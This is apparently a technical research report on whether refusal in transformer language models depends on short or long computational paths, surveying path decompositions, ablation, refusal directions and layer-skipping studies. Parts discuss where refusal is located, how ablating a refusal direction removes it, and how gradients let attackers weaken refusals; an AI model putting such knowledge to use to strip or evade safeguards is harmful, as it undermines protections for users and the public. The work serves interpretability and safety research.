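# Whether Refusal in Transformers Runs Through Short or Long Computational Paths

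## Refusal, residual connections and the meanings of "shallow"

Language models trained for public use decline some requests, which researchers call refusal. When a user asks for instructions for making a bomb, the model typically writes a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", then either stops or offers something harmless.

Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each add their result to a running sum. This lets information travel from the prompt to the output through the computations of many layers or very few. Nobody has yet established whether refusal depends on the long paths or the short ones. The answer affects what an attacker has to break and where a developer would have to strengthen the model.

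Evaluators usually measure both how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, combines the two rates into one index, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score highest. The company runs open-weight models locally and without outside safety classifiers, which matters because some commercial products put separate filters around the model. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in September 2026 that the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. Those blocks come from a separate system, and only a refusal that the language model itself writes can have a route through its layers.

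### How safety training produces refusal

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. A base model has little tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The base version produced harmful output for 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained chat version did so for none.

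Two kinds of training make the difference, usually in combination. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with the responses they want, which for harmful prompts are refusals, and adjust the weights to lower

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the desired response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. Preference optimization works from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of which response is better, then train the language model so that its own responses earn more reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as the point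 of reference.

Fine-tuning and preference optimization lead to much the same refusal behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. The Qwen and Yi models were trained with fine-tuning and the Gemma and Llama models with preference optimization, and both groups refused nearly all harmful requests.

Both objectives score only tokens, and training may change any weight that improves the score, so a short computational path to the words "I cannot" would score as well as a long one. Training can also build on behavior already present in the base model. When Qi and colleagues forced the base Llama model to open its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, presumably because ordinary text that opens this way seldom goes on to give the help it declined.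 *SafeEvo* (2026) extracts a refusal circuit from models that have had no safety training, then confines the training to the neurons in that circuit.

Newer models refuse in a less uniform way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward, and a bare refusal gets little. Much of the interpretability work on refusal uses older kinds of open models, which either comply or refuse and begin their refusals with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of Qi and colleagues' test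 cases. It is unclear how far findings about those models apply to a model that often gives a partial answer.

### The residual stream

For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned for that token during training. Each layer then adds to it twice. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, for token position $i$ and layer $l$,

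$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Attn is the attention module, a set of "heads" that work in parallel and gather information from position $i$ and all earlier positions. MLP is the multilayer perceptron, a module that processes one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector in proportion to the response. A layer has two modules, or sublayers, one attention and one MLP. The standalone term on the right of each equation is the skip connection, which carries the stream past the module unchanged.

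The equations leave out one operation, normalization. In the version from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), each module first normalizes its input to a standard scale, while the skip connection carries the stream without normalizing it.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to pick the next token. Since everything in the stream was added to it, the logits can be written as a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP.

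Each of those terms depends in turn on what earlier modules put into the stream. A path either passes through or skips each module, and its length is the number of modules it passes through. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, has 28 layers and therefore 56 modules. Suppose a neuron in the MLP of layer 27 responds directly to a token's embedding, which no earlier module has erased from the stream. This path skips 53 modules, passes through one, and skips the last two, so its length is one even though the neuron is near the top of the stack.

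Suppose a researcher can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by inspecting the residual stream after layer 14. By that point 28 modules have written to the stream, each with access to the output of those before it. The signal may be the product of a chain of all 28, but it could just as well have been present since layer 2. The layer number gives the researcher an upper limit on the length of the chain that produced the signal, and very little other information about it.

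Refusal cannot run through the shortest path, which skips every module. Skip connections stay within a single token position, and the first token of the response depends on the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. In a chat model, that position holds the same formatting token after every request, so the shortest path would carry the same information whether the user asked for a bomb recipe or a bread recipe. At least one attention module has to bring in the content of the request. In principle, a single attention head could produce the refusal by attending to a word that suggests harm and writing a vector into the residual stream that makes "I cannot" more likely.

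A neuron responds to the sum of its inputs, and this response generally differs from the sum of its responses to each input alone. Splitting the output into separate paths is therefore exact only in simplified networks, such as the two-layer, attention-only example that Ferrando and colleagues work through.

### Four senses of "shallow"

Researchers who call safety training or refusal "shallow" may be referring to any of four quantities. This report is concerned with path length, by which refusal is shallow if most of its effect on the output comes through paths that pass through few modules. No published study appears to have measured this directly for refusal.

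Layer position is much easier to measure, and many papers report it. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares the internal vectors of two ordinary prompts at each layer, then does the same for an ordinary and a malicious prompt. The two comparisons give similar results in the lower layers. A gap between them opens quickly from the middle layers on and then levels off, and the paper calls the layers where this happens "safety layers". The gap shows where a difference becomes visible, but not how many modules produced it.

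How well a layer separates harmful from harmless prompts is also a poor guide to whether the model uses that layer's signal to refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured this separation in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using Cohen's d, the gap between two group means in units of their spread, and found it was largest at layer 7, at 2.49. But no intervention strength at layer 7 met the experimenters' requirements for both suppressing and inducing refusal, and they chose layer 10 instead. They concluded that the layer 7 signal probably reflects something that correlates with harmfulness rather than the step that determines refusal.

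*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) looked for the weights that matter for refusal by transplanting parts of networks to see which would transfer it. In two model families, the MLPs mattered most, and layers 8 to 11 were repeatedly prominent. The paper acknowledges that this shows where the relevant information is, but not how the model computes with it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gets closer to identifying computational paths by examining a module's output before it is added to the residual stream. A refusal direction estimated from this output controlled refusal, while one of matched size estimated from the accumulated stream did not work properly. This is in tension with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who found usable directions in the accumulated stream in all 13 of their models. Even if the result holds, it identifies only the last module on a path.

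The phrase "shallow alignment" most often refers to token depth. Qi and colleagues use it for safety training that changes the model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of the response. In their extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, yet the rest of the answer would be certain to follow if that token appeared. Later papers such as *ShallowDefend* (2026) keep this meaning, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the effect from how SFT and DPO gradients behave at late positions.

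None of this concerns the path a computation takes through the network. The model runs the prompt through all its layers to produce even the first token of a response, so a refusal that depends entirely on the word "I" could still require a chain of fifty modules. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the depth of safety may have several dimensions, such as whether it survives later adaptation of the model.

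The remaining sense of "shallow" is a small change to the weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed effectively the same, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measures the size of the changes rather than their number, and also finds that DPO's are substantially smaller than those of SFT on refusals. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed parameters in nearly every weight matrix of nearly every layer, so a small update of that sort could adjust every step of a long chain of computation.

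In practice, papers can conflate these senses of "shallow". The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that this kind of training mostly changes a model's style and leaves its capabilities alone. That is a claim about content, and it does not determine any of the four quantities. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) nonetheless cites as support for it both the concentration of changes in early tokens and a theory that safety comes from small reorientations of decision directions. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that some refusal behavior may be modular, since researchers have found localized components, but denies that safety as a whole is therefore a filter added at the end.

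### How experiments test a route

Ablation means removing a component, by setting its output to zero or to an average, and seeing what changes. Csordás and colleagues ablate a whole layer by passing its input straight to the next one, which keeps the skip connection intact. Arditi and colleagues ablate a direction by subtracting the part of the residual stream that lies along the refusal direction. Activation patching replaces an internal value from one prompt with the value from another. If patching in a value from a harmless prompt makes the model answer a harmful one, that value matters to the refusal.

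A component's direct effect is its contribution to the logits that doesn't pass through any later module. Its indirect effect passes through later modules that use its output. The word "direct" can mislead because it describes only the path from the component to the logits, not the path leading up to the component. For example, a late MLP may push strongly and directly toward "I cannot" while its own input depends on a chain of forty modules.

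### Short path, long path or several at once

On the short-path account, refusal reaches the output mainly through paths that cross few modules. The model might do little more than recognize certain words and then favor a stock phrase. On the long-path account, refusal needs a chain of modules, for instance to work out what the user is asking for and what an answer would make possible. Shorter paths that carry the model's general tendency to comply could then bypass the chain.

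The accounts make opposite predictions about a simple experiment. Multiply the output of every module $M$ by a number $\alpha$ somewhat below one, and leave the skip connections alone:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, M(x)$$

If modules were linear, scaling each module's output by $\alpha$ would multiply the contribution of a path through $k$ modules by $\alpha^k$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a path through three modules keeps 73% of its strength and a path through thirty keeps about 4%. If refusal depends on a short path, it should outlast abilities that need long paths, and the weakened model should start failing hard questions while still refusing harmful ones. If refusal depends on a long path, it should disappear early, leaving a model that answers harmful requests fluently.

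Enough weakening will ruin any model, so the important result is the order in which its behaviors fail. A model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing without starting to comply. Arditi and colleagues faced the same problem and scored every response separately for typical refusal phrases and for harmful content.

Even a clear order would need careful interpretation. Normalization rescales each module's input and partly undoes the weakening, so $\alpha^k$ probably overstates the loss on long paths. If refusal normally beats compliance by a wide margin, that margin alone may also let it survive the weakening of a long path, so its survival would not show that the path is short.

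Refusal may also have several redundant routes of different lengths. A short route might detect blatantly harmful requests from their vocabulary, while a longer one handles requests whose harm depends on context. Weakening the modules would then remove refusals of the context-dependent requests first. Redundancy also makes ablation misleading, because another route may still produce the refusal after one is removed, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the removed route played no part.

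Some evidence suggests that Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, has parallel routes to refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction into two components. On ordinary prompts, steering with one component produced content-safety language, and steering with the other produced what the paper calls "meta-style deflection". Two separate circuits could explain this, and so could two classifiers that feed one shared refusal mechanism. Ablations at different layers favored separate circuits, because the components' effects differed most at layer 20 and were still distinct at layer 31.

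At layer 31, however, ablating the content-safety component also affected the other kind of prompt, by an estimated 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35). It also changed the wording of refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that a request is dangerous. The two circuits may therefore share some components near the output that affect phrasing. Because they respond to different kinds of request, they would count as redundant only if one harmful prompt could activate both. The ablations do not show how many modules are on either circuit.

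## How a residual network divides into short and long paths

A residual network is any network whose modules add their outputs to a running sum, as a transformer's do. The idea of treating such a network as a collection of paths comes from image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) calls this the "unraveled view" and illustrates it with a network of three modules.

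Call the input $y_0$ and the modules $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. The first module gives $y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0)$, and so on up to $y_3 = y_2 + f_3(y_2)$. Substituting each line into the next gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

This holds for any modules. If the modules are also linear, meaning that $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$, the brackets open into eight terms:

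$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1y_0 + f_2y_0 + f_3y_0 + f_2f_1y_0 + f_3f_1y_0 + f_3f_2y_0 + f_3f_2f_1y_0$$

Each term is one path. One path skips all three modules, three pass through one module, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. Each additional module doubles the number of paths, so $n$ modules give $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k}$ have length $k$. Path lengths therefore follow a binomial distribution centered on $n/2$.

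A 32-layer transformer, such as Llama-2-7B, has 64 modules and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ paths. If all paths count equally, their mean length is 32 modules, and about 97% are between 24 and 40 modules long. Only about 8.3 million paths, less than one in a trillion, pass through five modules or fewer. Refusal needs at least one attention module, but this rules out only about one path in four billion.

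### Counting paths and weighing them

Paths do not count equally. Suppose that each module multiplies whatever passes through it by a factor $g$. A path of length $k$ then has weight $g^k$, all the paths of that length together have weight $\binom{n}{k}g^k$, and the weighted mean length is

$$\frac{g}{1+g}\,n$$

With 64 modules, the weighted mean path length is 32 for $g = 1$, about 21 for $g = 0.5$, and about 6 for $g = 0.1$. Short paths can therefore dominate a network even when almost all of its paths are long. The experiment that would separate the short-path and long-path accounts of refusal scales every module by $\alpha$, which replaces $g$ with $\alpha g$. At $g = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the weighted mean falls only from 21.3 to 19.9, even though individual long paths lose most of their strength.

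Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derived the same fraction for very deep networks, with a quantity $\beta$ in place of $g$ that depends on the scale of the weights. They also showed that paths much shorter or longer than the dominant length contribute almost nothing. With a common weight initialization, $\beta$ is below one, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate at the start of training. The scale then grows, and the dominant paths get longer. Their proof relies on assumptions borrowed from the physics of magnetic materials, and they acknowledge that some of these are false for real networks. But they observed the scale parameters growing in a ten-layer network that learned to separate 50 clusters of points. If the same happens in language models, a path profile measured before safety training may not hold afterwards.

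### Deleting, shuffling and retraining

Veit and colleagues tested the unraveled view on a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. After training, they removed one of its 54 two-layer modules at a time, leaving the module's skip connection in place. Error rose modestly when they removed one of the few modules that reduce the image's resolution, and hardly changed otherwise. When they removed any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, its accuracy fell to chance.

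On the unraveled view, this is because VGG has a single path, which any deletion cuts, while deleting one module from the residual network leaves $2^{53}$ paths intact. Error also rose smoothly as the experimenters removed more modules at random, reaching about 20% with ten gone, and as they swapped more pairs of modules, which put later processing before earlier processing. They compared the paths to an ensemble because a group of separate networks would also degrade gradually as it lost members.

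Deletion is much harder on long paths than on short ones. If an experimenter removes $d$ of $n$ modules, the share of length-$x$ paths that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

Deleting ten of the 54 modules leaves 34% of the paths of length 5 intact, compared with 1.5% of those of length 17 and 0.04% of those of length 27. The network still worked fairly well after this deletion, so its performance probably depended mostly on short paths. Deletion alone cannot establish this, because later modules may simply still work when their input is slightly off.

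The experimenters therefore measured the gradient, the signal that training sends backward through the network to adjust its weights. After running a batch of images forward through the whole trained network, they chose $k$ modules at random and sent the gradient back through those and around the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each path length $k$. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules it crossed. They then multiplied its average size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and nearly all of the total came from paths of 5 to 17 modules. These effective paths make up 0.45% of the paths in the network.

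The weighting formula indicates roughly how strong the decay was. If each module passed on a quarter of the gradient, the weighted mean path length in a 54-module network would be 10.8 modules, and paths between 5 and 17 modules long would carry about 97.5% of the weight.

Finally, Veit and colleagues trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen modules for each batch, so the average path was 11.5 modules long and none exceeded 23. The network reached an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for one trained with all its modules, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths were evidently unnecessary for training this network. The experiment did not test whether a network trained with all its modules uses long paths to produce its answers.

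In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) built networks that were wide instead of deep, with several modules side by side at each step. A 14-layer version had an error rate of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. The task seems to have required some depth, but far less than 110 layers.

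Results from 2016 image classifiers are weak evidence about language models, which researchers have since measured separately. Those studies also use "effective depth" in other senses. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), for example, uses the term for the number of statistically distinguishable states the residual stream goes through, not for a path length.

### Paths through attention heads

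Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, worked out the paths for a network made only of attention. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each token. Each head $h$ has an attention pattern $P_h$, which sets how much each position draws from every other, and a weight matrix $W_h$, which transforms what it copies. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, and leaving out constant terms, the output is

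$$X^L = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L \in \{0,1,\dots,H\}} \big(P^L_{h_L}\cdots P^1_{h_1}\big)\, X\, \big(W^1_{h_1}\cdots W^L_{h_L}\big)$$

At each layer, a path either goes through one head or takes the skip connection, which is $h = 0$ in the formula, with both matrices equal to the identity. The number of paths of length $l$ is $\binom{L}{l}H^l$.

The main theorem of Dong and colleagues concerns what happens without skip connections. Every path must then pass through a head in every layer, and the rows of the matrix rapidly become identical. They call this rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. If $R$ measures how far the rows are from being identical, one layer changes it to at most

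$$R' \le \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\,R^3$$

where $\beta$ here limits the size of the weights and $d$ is the width of the vectors that each head compares. Suppose the fraction equals one and $R$ starts at 0.5. After one layer it is at most 0.125, after two about 0.002, and after three less than a hundred-millionth.

Dong and colleagues then removed the skip connections from three published language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed quickly. The MLPs did little to prevent this, though the researchers caution that removing the skip connections also gave the MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on.

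Later work has revised the details. A proof reviewed in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) shows that attention with normalization can settle at any rank, although Dong and colleagues thought that normalization made no difference. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proves that adding attention's output to the stream raises the rank of almost every input that is below full rank, even without MLPs. On this account, MLPs are needed mainly to produce features that no stack of attention layers could. A full-rank matrix can still have nearly identical rows. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports an earlier finding that transformers with skip connections can collapse if they lack normalization.

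Dong and colleagues infer that a transformer must depend on its short paths, since the long ones degenerate. This does not follow for refusal, because rank collapse removes the differences between token positions within one prompt, while refusal depends on differences between prompts. Even if every position ended up with the same vector, that vector could still differ between a request for a bomb recipe and one for a bread recipe. A long path could therefore still carry a general signal of harm after losing the information about which word was where.

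They also tested paths by length, using six-layer networks with two or three heads per layer. The three small tasks were memorizing random labels for 500 English sentences, sorting eight letters into alphabetical order, and deciding which of ten points on a plane lie on the outer boundary of the set. After normal training, they randomly chose paths of a given length and scored the sum of those paths' outputs. Paths of length one reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Paths of length zero carried no useful information, as one would expect for tasks that require comparing tokens.

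The paper's conclusion that a transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths goes further than its test supports. A path that is useless alone may still correct the errors of others, which could be tested by removing it from the full sum. Long paths are also more numerous. A model with six layers and two heads per layer has 12 paths of length one and 240 of length four, so many weak contributions could add up to a strong one. None of the paper's tasks involves anything like judging what a request is for.

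### The count depends on the unit

In Dong and colleagues' formula, each layer offers $H$ ways through and only one way around. If every path counts equally, the mean length is

$$\frac{H}{1+H}\,L$$

For a network of 32 layers with 32 heads each, the mean path length is 31.0 out of a possible 32 when each head is counted separately. The same computation gives a mean of 16 when each attention module is counted as a single unit.

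MLPs behave in the same way. BERT's base version has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP of 3,072 neurons. If each attention layer and each MLP counts as one module, the mean path length is 12 out of 24. Counting each head separately raises the mean to 17.1, and also counting each neuron separately raises it to 23.1. Counting smaller parts makes almost any transformer appear to consist of long paths.

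Dong and colleagues plotted the distribution of path lengths for several well-known models and found GPT-3 the most concentrated on long paths. They suggested that this might make GPT-3 inefficient, and pointed to evidence that far smaller models could match it. But their distribution depends only on the number of layers and heads, so it would be the same for a GPT-3 with random weights.

Researchers count paths and their lengths in different ways. Veit and colleagues report effective paths of 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers, because each module contains two layers. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) counts in layers, so a two-layer block offers one path of length 2 and one of length 0. Abdi and Nahavandi count every combination of parallel modules that could be switched on, which gives $2^{kn}$ combinations for $n$ steps of $k$ modules. For 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, that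 would be $2^{1024}$ combinations with an average of 512 heads in each, although information can pass through at most 32 heads in sequence.

The total contribution of paths of a given length is less arbitrary than the number of such paths. Splitting an attention module into heads increases the number of paths but leaves the total contribution of each length unchanged, because the heads' outputs add up to the module's output. This is exact for linear modules. Splitting a layer into attention and MLP can change path lengths, however, because the MLP takes the attention module's output as part of its input, so a single layer can add two steps to a path. Measuring path length in modules accounts for that order and doesn't depend on the number of heads. A claim that refusal uses short paths should therefore be based on how much those paths contribute rather than how many there are.

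### Nonlinear modules do not add up path by path

Real modules are not linear, and a very small network can show the consequences. Suppose the stream holds a single number, which starts at 1. The first module copies its input, so $f_1(x) = x$. The second is a neuron with a threshold, $f_2(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 3)$, which outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1.5. The first module raises the stream from 1 to 2. The second then outputs 1, so the stream ends at 3.

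| Path | Output when run alone | Gradient after a full forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Skips both modules | 1 | 1 |
| Module 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Module 2 only | 0 | 2 |
| Module 1, then module 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of the paths | 2 | 6 |
| Whole network | 3 | 6 |

The outputs of the separate paths add up to 2, but the network produces 3. The second module receives 1 through the skip connection and 1 from the first module, and it needs both to reach its threshold. The extra 1 in the network's output therefore can't be attributed to any single path. The same would be true of the output of a refusal neuron that needed both "the topic is explosives" and "the user wants instructions".

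Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give a version of the path sum for nonlinear networks. With each module scaled by a factor $\lambda$, it begins

$$z + \lambda\sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

The two-module term is the later module's sensitivity at the original input, multiplied by what the earlier module added. This is different from $F_j(F_i(z))$, which applies one module to another's output. In the example, the second module has no sensitivity at an input of 1, so these terms again give 2. The expansion works when each module changes the stream only slightly, but it misses the effect of a larger change that pushes a neuron over its threshold.

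In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a decomposition that stays exact. They run the network with every combination of modules switched on or off, then assign to each set of modules only the effect that none of its smaller subsets explains. In the two-module example, the output is 1 with both modules off, 2 with only the first on, 1 with only the second on, and 3 with both on. The joint effect is $3 - 2 - 1 + 1 = 1$, which is the missing unit. In a linear network, the effect assigned to a set equals the contribution of the path through exactly those modules. The size of the set, which they call its order, therefore naturally extends path length to nonlinear networks.

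They applied this to two standard image networks, with 8 and 16 modules. Adding or averaging the outputs of the reduced networks reproduced the full network's output poorly. In the smaller network, the result matched the full network's top choice for only 0.6% of images. They then squared the effect of each set of modules and summed the squares over all sets of the same size. These totals peaked at sets of five modules in the smaller network and ten in the larger. The average squared effect of a single set rose toward the larger sets and was greatest for all the modules together, so the peaks do not merely reflect how many sets of each size there are. In the smaller network, sets of up to three modules accounted for only about 14% of the total. Squared effects do not translate directly into shares of the output, since the effects can partly cancel. Even so, these networks appear to depend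 on many modules acting together, which is hard to reconcile with an ensemble of shallow networks.

Yan and colleagues also weakened every module by a common factor, as the proposed test of refusal would. In the smaller network, the average order fell from 5.0 at full strength to 1.1 at a tenth of it, as expected if weakening affects long chains most. The network's top choice also changed quickly, staying the same for 94% of images at a factor of 0.95, 73% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. So a test on a language model would probably have to stay close to full strength, where short and long routes differ less.

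The exact method needs $2^n$ runs for a network with $n$ modules, which came to 65,536 for the larger image network. A 64-module transformer would need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ runs per prompt, so attributing a refusal to its paths requires approximations.

### A short gradient path can depend on the whole network

The gradients of the four paths in the table do add up to the correct total, 6. The path that skips the first module and passes through the second has a gradient of 2, but only because the first module has pushed the stream over the threshold at which the second responds. Without the first module, this gradient would be zero.

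Veit and colleagues also ran every module forward before choosing a path for the backward pass. Their effective paths of 5 to 17 modules therefore show how sensitivity to the input spreads through the full trained network, not whether 5 to 17 modules could produce the same answer alone. They also multiplied the average gradient size by the number of paths, which leaves out cancellation between gradients that point in opposite directions.

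The gradient through a module may not reflect how much that module contributes to a refusal, because gradients describe the effect of small changes. If a model refuses by such a wide margin that no small change to the prompt makes any difference, the gradient through the modules responsible could be close to zero even though they determine the whole response. Gradients are more useful to an attacker because they indicate which changes to a prompt would weaken the refusal. Some attacks reweight the gradient along skip connections for this purpose.

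### Attention patterns have paths of their own

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) expands small attention-only language models into paths and examines what each can do. The path that skips every layer depends only on the current token, so it can learn little more than which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through one attention head can also use an earlier token, so it can complete phrases such as "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". But a head that learns both also raises the probability of "keep ... in bay", because it cannot represent the three words jointly.

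Leaving MLPs aside, the shortest paths usable for refusal run through a single attention head and amount to something like a weighted list of words. Such a list could count "kill" toward refusal and "Python" against it, which would handle a question about killing a Python process, but it could not capture that two harmless words are dangerous in combination. A path through a head and then an MLP could capture this, and its length is only two.

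Elhage and colleagues obtained their sums of paths by freezing attention patterns. They imagine running the model once to record where each head attends, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, the output of an attention-only model is a linear function of the tokens (apart from normalization) and equals the sum of its paths. In any layer after the first, the fixed patterns depend on what earlier layers wrote to the stream during the first run.

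Earlier layers can affect a head through its query, keys or values, all of which are computed from the stream. The query at the position receiving information is compared with the key at each position the head might copy from, and this determines where the head attends. The values are what it copies. When an earlier head contributes to one of these, Elhage and colleagues call this query, key or value composition. Value composition joins two heads into a longer path. Query and key composition change where the second head attends, but do not lengthen a path in the frozen model.

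Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, counts the terms for two layers of attention. The second layer reads the stream three times, and each reading can take either the original embedding or the first layer's addition, which gives eight combinations. The first layer's own output and the route that skips both layers bring the total to ten terms, compared with four in the frozen model. Taylor notes that even the list of ten is approximate, because attention weights do not respond linearly to their inputs.

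The best-known circuit in these models relies on key composition. If a text contains "the quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown", the model predicts "fox". A head in the first layer records, at the position of "fox", that the previous word was "brown". A head in the second layer, at the later "brown", attends to the position with that record and copies "fox" to the output. In the frozen model, the path from "fox" to the output passes through only the second-layer head, although the prediction depends on both heads.

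Refusal could involve the same kind of hidden chain. Suppose a head at the last position of the prompt can copy from two words. Full attention to "bomb" would add 4 units in favor of "I cannot", and attention to the other word adds nothing. If the head divides its attention equally, it contributes 2 units. Now suppose earlier layers detect that the user wants to make the bomb, and this raises the head's attention to "bomb" from 0.5 to 0.9 and its contribution to 3.6 units. An analysis with frozen attention assigns all 3.6 units to a path of length one, from the embedding of "bomb" through a single head to the output. Yet 1.6 of those units depend on the earlier layers, which may have changed the attention through a chain of forty modules.

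A seemingly direct route from a harmful word to a refusal may therefore be either a short path or a long one. To support the short-path account, an experimenter would have to recompute the head's attention without the contributions of earlier layers and check that it still focuses on the word.

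## How far language models build one layer's work on another's

To measure how much later layers depend on an earlier one, Csordás and colleagues skipped the earlier layer and recomputed everything after it in several Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They wanted to know whether language models build on the results of earlier layers or only spread similar work over more steps. Veit and colleagues had found that removing a module from their image networks reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggested that the networks' layers did not depend much on one another.

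### Skipping one layer at a time

The experimenters ran a prompt through the model and recorded $h_l$, the residual stream entering each layer $l$. They then ran the same prompt without layer $s$ and recorded the altered stream, $\bar{h}_l$. For each later layer $l$, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

Layer $l$ adds the update $h_{l+1}-h_l$ to the residual stream. A score of 0 means that removing layer $s$ leaves this update unchanged, and a score of 1 means that the change is as large as the update. The analysis uses the highest score across tokens and prompts, because a model might need deep computation only occasionally.

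The main tests used ten grade-school math problems and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Skipping a layer changed the updates made by later layers considerably if it was in the first half of the model, but only a little if it was in the second half. The effect on the model's predictions was about as large in both cases. The late layers therefore seem to do work that matters to the predictions but depends little on other late layers.

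If layer $l$ adds the same update without layer $s$, paths that run through both layers probably contribute little. Most of the effective paths in this model would then pass through only a few of the 80 modules in its upper half. The result does not limit path length in the lower half.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth. For much of the first half, updates tended to point against the existing stream, which erases information, but past the middle they mostly reinforced it. The size of each update relative to the stream also dropped near the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which converts the stream at an intermediate layer directly into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. Its predictions began to resemble the model's final predictions around the middle. The researchers concluded that the second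 half mostly refines next-token probabilities.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later positions, except for some layers at the very top. This suggests that the model hardly uses what the late layers compute at one token when it processes the tokens that follow.

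The same division appeared in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the version tuned to follow instructions, although every layer had a somewhat greater effect on later tokens. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly built on one another's work at earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40, so the change does not always come at the halfway point.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

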